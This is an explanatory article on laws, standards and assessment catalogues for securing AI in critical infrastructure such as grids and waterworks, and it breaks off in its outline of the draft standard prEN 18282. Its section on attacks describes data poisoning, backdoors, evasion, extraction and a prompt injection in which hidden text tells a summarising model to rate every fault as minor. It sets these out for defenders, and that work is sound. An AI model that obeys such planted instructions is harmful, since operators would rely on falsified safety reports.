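# Security standards and assessment catalogues for AI in critical infrastructure

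## What is being protected, and what kinds of document set the rules?

Security standards and assessment catalogues for AI in critical infrastructure are laws, technical standards, audit criteria and official guides on how organisations that run power grids, waterworks, hospitals, banks and railways should secure the AI systems they use. Parliaments wrote a few of these, and standards committees, cybersecurity agencies and research institutes wrote the rest. Some were still drafts in December 2026. A grid company that installs a model to forecast electricity demand may have to consider half a dozen of these documents and work out which ones it must obey.

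Critical infrastructure means facilities and services whose failure would seriously harm the public, and the organisation that runs them is the operator. Under the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of December 2022, infrastructure is critical if an "essential service" needs it. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive's annex lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health and drinking water. American law instead defines critical infrastructure by the damage its loss would cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the usual reference is still a 2001 statute, which covers systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

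Neither definition settles whether a particular waterworks counts as critical infrastructure. Germany's umbrella act on the physical protection of critical installations, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, covers ten sectors. The official text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2026), sets the usual threshold at 500,000 residents supplied by one installation. A town waterworks with 80,000 customers normally falls outside the act, although the authorities can designate smaller installations. The United States tried to draw up a list instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

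### Where AI sits in a plant

Operators of critical infrastructure run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office and business work such as billing, email and personnel files. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers, signals and valves. Engineers commonly arrange the two in a hierarchy called the Purdue Model, which runs from the machinery at level 0 up to the company network at level 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a version that matches AI uses to each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Germany.

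- Level 0 holds field devices such as sensors and actuators. Their AI role is mostly to supply the measurements from which models learn.
- Level 1 holds local controllers, the small industrial computers that regulate one process or line. Some newer ones run a compact, pre-trained model that spots anomalies on the spot.
- Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens through which staff watch a process. A model can search this data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert them.
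- Level 3 covers the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past measurements. Models use it to predict when a machine will need maintenance.
- Levels 4 and 5, which the guide treats together, are the business and enterprise networks. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text from written instructions, can streamline workflows here, and other models can compare IT and OT data to detect threats.

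Predictive models, which forecast or classify, are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. LLMs are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This division is common practice but not guaranteed, because OT vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work.

### Security and safety

Information security protects three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the information; a hospital loses it when patient records leak. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information, so the pressure reading on a screen is the one the sensor took. Availability means people can reach the information and the system in time to use them. An office can often work without a file server for an afternoon, but a grid control centre cannot wait that long for its measurements,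 so availability and integrity usually matter more in OT than in an office.

Safety is freedom from conditions that cause death, injury or damage to property or the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the device that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so German texts need careful reading.

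Security and safety can fail independently. An intruder who copies a utility's network diagrams breaches security but injures nobody, while a badly calibrated sensor can flood a street without any intruder. The two can also conflict. Locking a terminal after three wrong passwords is sound practice in an office, but in a control room during an emergency it may keep someone from closing a valve. An assessment that covers only security can therefore pass a system that is unsafe to run.

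### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems face all the threats that ordinary software does, from stolen passwords to unpatched servers, and have additional weaknesses because they learn from data. Many later documents borrow their vocabulary for these weaknesses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. The goals correspond closely to the three security properties, except that researchers in this field say "privacy" where security staff would say "confidentiality".

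In *data poisoning*, an attacker inserts or changes samples in the training data. For example, someone who had taken over a few thousand smart meters could report false consumption for months, until the grid company's forecasting model learned to underestimate evening demand. Researchers have poisoned models that detect anomalies in network traffic, an application close to infrastructure. A backdoor is a subtler variant in which the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input.

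*Model poisoning* manipulates the model's parameters directly, rather than the training data. It is most common where several parties train a model jointly without pooling their records, each sending updates to a central server. If five hospitals train a diagnostic model this way, an attacker inside one of them can corrupt the model that all five use. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can do the same by delivering a model that contains malicious code.

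*Evasion* happens after training. The attacker alters an input so that it still resembles the original but makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which altered images made vision systems misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and others in which malicious traffic went undetected by network intrusion detectors. At a substation, an attacker could space and shape a series of harmful commands so that the monitoring model classes them as routine.

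*Prompt injection* is an attack on LLMs, which receive their designer's instructions and the text they process in one stream. The attacker adds instructions to that text. Suppose a water company uses an LLM to summarise contractors' inspection reports, and one report contains an instruction, hidden in white type, to rate every fault as minor. This is the indirect form, because the attacker never interacts with the LLM. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions as a user.

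*Extraction* means obtaining information about a model or its training data. By querying a model, an attacker may recover parts of its training data, such as patient details, or find out whether a certain person's record was in it. Process measurements deserve the same concern, because a model can retain readings that the plant would have discarded within a day. The attacker may also extract details of the model itself. With a stolen copy of a fault detector, the attacker can privately test inputs designed to evade it until one works.

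A less familiar threat to availability is the energy-latency attack, which slows a model down by feeding it inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. This wastes money in an office, but in a control process with strict timing, a correct answer that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one.

Defences against all of these are weaker than those in cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, and most countermeasures remain in use only because they have worked in tests so far. An assessor can therefore ask an operator for test results but can hardly expect a guarantee.

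### Failures without an attacker

NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves out inaccuracy and other faults that arise without an adversary. Operators may well face these faults more often than attacks. A model *drifts* when operating conditions diverge from those in its training data. For example, if a waterworks replaces its pumps, a model that learned the vibrations of the old ones starts to misjudge the new ones. An LLM can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false statement, such as a torque value that appears in no manual. Staff who rely on a model for years can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and they overlook problems that the model fails to detect.

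A detector that is 99 per cent accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. If it checks 10,000 normal readings a day and wrongly flags one per cent of them, it raises 100 false alarms. If one real fault also occurs each day and the detector catches it, 100 of the 101 alarms are false, and control-room staff will soon stop checking them. This is why CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often real events occur.

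### Which documents bind, and whom

**Laws** bind everyone in their scope, and a public authority enforces them. An EU regulation applies directly, while an EU directive obliges member states to pass their own laws, which can take time. Governments had to transpose the Critical Entities Resilience Directive by 17 October 2024, but Germany's KRITIS Umbrella Act has applied only since 17 March 2026, as Technology's Legal Edge's *KRITIS Umbrella Act now in effect* (2026) notes. The directive leaves cybersecurity to its companion, the NIS2 Directive, and the German act likewise excludes purely IT security incidents. Supervision depends on the service. The Federal Network Agency oversees electricity and gas, the financial regulator BaFin oversees most financial firms, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) oversees data storage and processing. The EU AI Act adds duties for the AI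 system itself. Those for high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

**Harmonised standards** are voluntary, but following them can have legal effect. For the AI Act, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes them at the European Commission's request. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirements. A company that chooses another route has to show for itself that it meets them.

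The first standard for high-risk AI to gain this status was EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in its most recent listing. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, and citation would have to follow. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard whose enquiry goes well and to hold any comments over for the next edition, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. A text with near-legal effect can therefore pass with known objections unanswered. The openness of the process is already a concern, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman pressed the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards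 are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

**Voluntary management standards** describe how an organisation should assign responsibility, review risks and correct mistakes in a particular area. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI. International committees write these standards, and certification bodies audit organisations that want a certificate. The related IEC 62443 series is more technical and covers industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant operators, whole systems and single components.

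**Control lists** are catalogues of individual measures, such as restricting access or keeping logs, from which an organisation selects what fits its risk. The best known is NIST's Special Publication 800-53. NIST is also preparing AI versions of it, called overlays, for five kinds of use, from LLM assistants to groups of software agents. On 20 October 2026 the project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a presidential order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

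**Criteria catalogues** are lists of requirements worded so that an assessor can decide whether each one is met. Germany has two prominent ones, both first published in 2021. The BSI wrote AIC4 for cloud AI services, and an independent auditor issues an attestation, which is a report on whether a service meets it. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS wrote an AI assessment catalogue for testing individual applications.

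**Official guidance** is not binding, and nobody checks whether an operator follows it. The joint guide on AI in OT ends with a disclaimer that all actions under it are voluntary, and the NIST taxonomy has a footnote disclaiming "the force or effect of law". The same will hold for the critical infrastructure version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency first outlined in its *Concept Note* in April 2026.

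### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Contracts are the most common way to make a standard or guidance binding. An operator can write it into its purchase terms, and the vendor must then comply under ordinary contract law. CISA suggests clauses that require vendors to disclose the AI inside a product, report signs that it gives improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. A large buyer can set terms for a whole market. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, sought comments in June 2026 on a draft clause for safeguarding data in AI purchases, ExecutiveGov reported. Small utilities lack this leverage and mostly accept the vendor's terms.

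A regulator can also make a voluntary text mandatory by referring to it. A private power company can ignore SP 800-53, but federal agencies must use it because FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, refers to it. The European counterpart is citation in the Official Journal, which gives an advantage to those who follow the cited standard but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

The KRITIS-Dachgesetz contains no sector-specific rules and requires only "suitable and proportionate" protective measures, according to the government's reasons for the law, printed by the Bundestag. Because this requirement is so general, an operator that has to show an authority that its measures were suitable will use a recognised standard, even if no law names it.

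Documents with equal force may cover quite different things. For example, if a water company rents a cloud service to predict pump failures, ISO/IEC 27001 covers the company, AIC4 covers the rented service, the Fraunhofer catalogue covers the prediction application, and parts of IEC 62443 cover the controller on the pump. A certificate for one of these provides little information about the other three.

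| Document | Force in December 2026 | Who checks | Object assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Law, through national acts | National authorities | Organisation |
| KRITIS-Dachgesetz | Law in Germany | Authority for the service | Organisation and its installations |
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Market surveillance authorities; outside assessors for some systems | Single application |
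| EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard | Provider or outside assessor | Organisation (the AI provider) |
| prEN 18282 | Draft European standard | Nobody yet | Single application |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary management standard | Certification bodies | Organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary management standard | Certification bodies | Organisation |
| IEC 62443 series | Voluntary technical standard | Certification bodies | Organisation, system or component, depending on the part |
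| NIST SP 800-53 | Control list; binding on US federal agencies | The agencies' assessors | Organisation and its IT systems |
| NIST overlays for AI | Control list in development | Nobody yet | Single application and its components |
| BSI AIC4 | Criteria catalogue | Independent auditors | Service |
| Fraunhofer AI assessment catalogue | Criteria catalogue | In-house or outside testers | Single application |
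| CISA joint guide on AI in OT | Official guidance | Nobody | None; advice to the operator |

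## When does the law require an AI system in critical infrastructure to be assessed?

In the European Union, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, and much of the AI in a typical plant falls outside that class. The company that supplies a high-risk system normally carries out the assessment itself. The operator's security duties come mainly from cybersecurity and resilience laws, which apply whether or not the operator uses AI.

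### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. It applies only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Under critical infrastructure, point 2 of that annex lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

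The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how officials read both provisions. The Commission notes that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The authorities that enforce the Act will probably still use it as a starting point. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article by lawyers dated 12 November, still refers to the guidance as a draft.

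### Which services and which operators

Point 2 lists six services, while the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) lists eleven sectors. Point 2 leaves out hospitals and banks, but a hospital's diagnostic software can be high-risk as a medical device, and a bank's credit scoring can be high-risk under another point of Annex III. Railways and aviation have their own product laws, which are to adopt the AI Act's requirements in their own form.

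The European Commission ties the six services to a 2023 EU list of essential services, which settles several questions about what they cover. Water supply includes waste water, and digital infrastructure includes cloud providers, data centres, internet exchange points and public telecoms networks. Oil and hydrogen are excluded. The nuclear parts of a nuclear power station are also excluded, though safety components in its electrical parts may be covered.

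The draft adds that an AI system is high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified its operator as a critical entity under CER. A German town waterworks with 80,000 customers is normally too small for that, so its AI pressure monitor would not be high-risk, although the same product would be high-risk in a city of a million people.

Suppliers have to classify a product before they sell it, but they may not know which customers a government has identified. The Commission replies that a supplier can build to the high-risk requirements anyway. An operator can also require compliance in its tender without revealing its status.

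### What counts as a safety component

The current definition comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

The purpose test depends on what the provider (the Act's word for the supplier) writes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The failure test depends on what could happen if the system failed, whatever the provider has written. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, drift and late outputs. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to improve efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a fault could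 produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

For infrastructure the European Commission applies a narrower test. The AI system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and it must do so through one of six safety functions:

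- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect could lead to such harm;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something is abnormal;
- controlling or limiting harm while the infrastructure runs;
- mitigating the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

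This list does not include the failure test. The draft also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, such as a tool that detects intrusions into a grid company's network. Whoever classifies a system should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm.

This reading may not hold after the July amendment. The new Article 6(1a) confirms that AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, convenience or efficiency is not a safety component. But Article 6(1b) provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for infrastructure. Recital 55 of the AI Act supports the Commission's reading, because it describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people and property. However, recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles,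 so the final guidelines will have to address the conflict.

### Where the draft draws the line

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing trouble tickets |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic; recognising heavy objects on weak bridges; live translation between drivers and the control centre | Traffic analysis that does not itself change signals; predictive maintenance |
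| Water | Pressure monitoring; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site; anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control room; imbalance forecasts |

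Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it "enriches" a human operator's decisions. Yet elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect classification.

The draft is no clearer on maintenance. Detecting worn parts is one of the six safety functions, but the draft excludes predictive maintenance of roads and pipelines because other safeguards exist. Yet the Commission counts the bridge system's role as an additional safeguard as a reason to include it. The draft also excludes components that only prevent damage by third parties, which seems to be the sole purpose of a perimeter camera.

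### Is the gateway too narrow?

Critics of a narrow reading can find their strongest example in the draft, which discusses a model that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals. The European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but concludes that the system is not high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. Yet according to the Commission's summary of Recital 55, the infrastructure category is meant to address large-scale dangers to life and health and appreciable disruption of social and economic life. A long power cut causes both kinds of harm, even if no equipment breaks.

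Another weakness of the outage-warning example is that it does not discuss missed warnings. The Commission is right that a false warning causes no outage, but staff who have come to rely on the model may not notice a problem that the model misses.

The main argument for keeping the high-risk category narrow is proportionality. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the category broadly and kept it targeted and safety-based. Legislators took a similar view in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, where they warned that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A broad category could also discourage safety improvements. A grid company that adds a warning model to protection relays that already work makes its grid safer, but it might not add the model if doing so triggered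 the full set of high-risk duties.

That argument is convincing where independent protection exists, but much weaker for a forecast that operators act on without a second source. The provider also has to classify the system before sale, but whether a working backup exists depends on the plant. An operator should therefore ask the provider which backup it assumed when classifying the system, and check that its own plant has that backup.

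### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system that meets the Annex III description can still fall outside the high-risk class if it has little influence on decisions. Article 6(3) lists four grounds, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that people then make. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals or AI that is high-risk under the product route.

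These grounds fit AI systems that handle school admissions or visa files better than those that control pumps. An AI system that directly protects a plant from physical harm is unlikely to be doing a narrow procedural task, and the European Commission finds that no ground applies to the fire alarm in its data centre example. Adding a human sign-off is not enough by itself to make a ground apply. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not help either, because the Commission assesses linked components together, including AI agents that work jointly towards a high-risk purpose.

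A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, where operators can look it up. Authorities can reject the classification and fine a provider that used it to evade the rules. But a provider that decides its product is not a safety component does not have to register it under this procedure. In infrastructure, that decision will be far more common, and operators will have to ask the provider for its reasoning.

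### Dates, and the systems already in place

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. They will now apply to Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Late standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

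If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union legislators made clear that this exemption applies by type and model. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a pressure monitor in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without an assessment. Equipment in waterworks and substations often runs for decades, so unassessed systems could remain in use for a long time. Models that drift need retraining, so much will depend on when retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this may include systems at some municipal utilities.

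### Why providers assess themselves

Article 43(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk infrastructure systems to assess those systems themselves, under a procedure called "internal control". The procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor authorised by a member state (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, then uses the technical documentation to check that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Infrastructure systems go into a national register instead of the EU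 database.

According to Recital 125 of the AI Act, European Union legislators limited outside assessment in the first phase because the risks of stand-alone AI differ from the product safety risks that professional certifiers have experience with. Biometric systems are the only Annex III group for which the Act provides outside assessment. The codes that define what a notified body may assess likewise cover regulated products and biometrics but not infrastructure. A supplier can still hire an auditor, but the report has no special status under the Act.

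The exception is an infrastructure system that also falls under a product law to which the AI Act applies in full, such as the pressure equipment law. Its provider follows the procedure in that law, which may involve an outside body. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to infrastructure by a delegated act, without a new law.

Self-assessment has a weakness, since the company that wants to sell the product also judges it. Market surveillance authorities provide an outside check later and can demand the documents. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is the central market surveillance authority, and BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services.

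### What the AI Act asks of the operator

An operator that buys a high-risk system is its "deployer", and Article 26 gives it duties of its own:

- It must use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.
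- It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.
- It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at the workplace.

Operators do not need to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of some other deployers, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure systems. But Article 73 gives the provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents. The provider is unlikely to meet that deadline unless the operator informs it immediately.

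An operator also becomes the provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, if a water company buys a general LLM assistant and uses it to decide when to close valves to prevent flooding, the company has to do the conformity assessment. Under the European Union's amended Article 25, the original supplier must help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The operator should therefore read the supplier's terms before starting the project.

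### Duties that apply whatever the AI Act says

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, and it covers far more organisations than point 2 does. In most cases it applies to companies in its listed sectors with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. It covers some, such as domain name service providers, at any size. Large companies in the most critical sectors are "essential entities", which authorities may inspect at any time. Most others are "important entities", and authorities act only when they have signs that one has broken the rules. Both must manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from their suppliers, and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

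CER deals with non-cyber threats, from floods to sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators it covers. An identified operator must assess its risks within nine months of being notified and take resilience measures within ten months. It also becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. Banks and digital infrastructure are exempt from most of these CER duties because other EU laws cover them.

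Neither directive mentions a conformity assessment for AI. The operator's general duty to protect the networks and information systems it uses also covers AI systems, so the demand forecast still belongs in the NIS2 risk analysis even though it is not high-risk under the AI Act.

Germany's NIS2 law took effect on 6 December 2025. Most companies it covers do not have to submit regular evidence of compliance, but the BSI can ask for it. Under section 39 of the BSI Act, operators of critical installations must prove compliance every three years through audits, tests or certifications. They must also report any defects the auditors found. Energy networks and plants follow separate rules under energy law, with security catalogues from the Federal Network Agency.

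In the BSI's procedure, auditors grade the operator's information security management system and its business continuity management on a maturity scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 the management system exists only as a plan. At level 3 it is in place and documented, and at level 5 the operator also reviews and improves it regularly. Attack detection has its own scale, from 0 to 5. The grades describe how well the organisation manages security across the installation, so a waterworks could reach level 4 without anyone having tested its pump-failure model against manipulated sensor data. The BSI produced a draft on proof procedures in 2026, so an operator should check which version applies before commissioning an audit.

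The **Cyber Resilience Act**, an EU regulation that sets security requirements for hardware and software products with a digital connection, can save a provider some duplicate work. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added in July 2026, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must cover that part. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

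An operator that builds a model purely for its own use cannot use the shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market. For certain products that the regulation classes as important or critical, the cybersecurity part of the assessment must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure, which can require an outside body even where the AI Act allows self-assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for infrastructure.

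### The United States

US federal law has no equivalent of the high-risk class for infrastructure. The NIST and CISA documents on AI are voluntary for private operators. But the electricity sector has binding cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body with a legal mandate, writes them, and they become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Regional bodies audit compliance, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

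The NERC CIP standards cover a device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. Operators then sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, and the controls depend on the category. A model that sends switching commands to a large substation would meet the 15-minute test, but one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. The test is close to the failure test that the European Commission left out of its infrastructure list, except that NERC is concerned with the reliability of supply and the AI Act with harm to people and property. CIP auditors check things such as access, patches and configuration changes, not whether a forecast is accurate.

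The CIP standards mostly leave out local distribution networks, and other sectors have lighter rules. Water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have assessed their risks, including those to electronic systems. They do not send the agency the assessment itself.

### Four other countries

Britain, China, Singapore and Australia also regulate the operator first and treat AI as one of the operator's systems. British operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Regulators commonly assess these measures using the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. The British government's AI cyber security code of practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

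China and Singapore set fixed intervals for assessments. Under China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, operators must test their security and assess risks at least once a year, either themselves or through a service provider. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of such infrastructure to assess risks every year and commission an audit at least every two years. Singapore's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary.

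Australia relies more on company boards. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators of many kinds of critical asset to keep a written risk management programme and file a board-approved annual report on it. A director may have to answer for a risk that an AI system creates, even though no assessor has to examine the system.

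## What do the technical standards for AI security require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it contains no figures or test methods, so technical standards have to supply them. The European standard for cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was still a draft in December 2026. Under its outline, the provider works through a list of attacks, takes measures against the relevant ones, tests the system and documents the results. A baseline from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and the international guide ISO/IEC 27090 are both finished and cover similar topics, but neither creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

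### What Article 15 leaves open

The article requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as robust as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through a backup or a fail-safe plan. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs are reused as training data.

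Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

A supplier cannot test a pressure monitor for water mains against this wording because it does not specify how much false data the monitor must tolerate in training, how much the attacker is assumed to know about the model, or what record would satisfy an authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore requires the standards bodies to include, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

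The request also defines accuracy as the system's ability to do the task for which it was designed, of which statistical accuracy is only one measure. The difference matters in infrastructure, where the events of interest are rare. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a burst pipe, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 per cent of the time but misses every burst.

### From request to legal effect

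The European Commission's June 2025 request for standards replaced one from 2023 and covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Three areas (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) correspond to Article 15 of the AI Act, and the Commission wants the resulting standards to fit together. The cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5) and take account of ETSI's work and the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements. Each harmonised standard needs an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act and lists any relevant requirement the standard leaves out.

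JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the standards, dates from June 2021. Its experts join through the national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend meetings to point out problems early but do not write the text. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the cybersecurity draft for public enquiry on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

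In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They also had a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reported that two weeks earlier the boards had frozen new AI projects that the Commission had not requested.

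The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026. Without them, every provider has to interpret Article 15 alone, which is hardest for small suppliers. But when a draft skips the vote, the Commission's review before citation is the last chance to catch a mistake. In that review, the Commission checks whether the standard fits the law, not whether a test works in a substation.

Even after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Citation also takes time. The quality management standard EN 18286 was cited three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

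If the cybersecurity standard is published as planned on 12 January 2027 and citation again takes three months, providers will have it in mid-April. They would then have less than eight months to redesign, test and document their products before the high-risk rules for infrastructure start on 2 December 2027. That is little time for a product that a utility orders a year or more in advance.

### What prEN 18282 covers

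The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), applies to high-risk AI systems, but providers of other systems can use it too. It covers only weaknesses that arise because a system uses AI. It excludes passwords, network separation and software patches, although AI systems depend on them, according to the draft. Providers feed the results of applying it into their overall risk management for the AI system, rather than into a separate risk management system. Another draft, prEN 18228, covers that overall risk management.

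The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, and their order is also the order of work:

- **Framework (clause 5).** The provider sets out how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate to each other, and which outcomes it has to reach.
- **Circumstances (clause 6).** It describes where and how the system will run and identifies the assets that need protection. A binding annex deals with AI-specific assets.
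- **Vulnerabilities, threats and risks (clauses 7 to 9).** It looks for weaknesses, identifies the attacks that could exploit them, and decides which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept.
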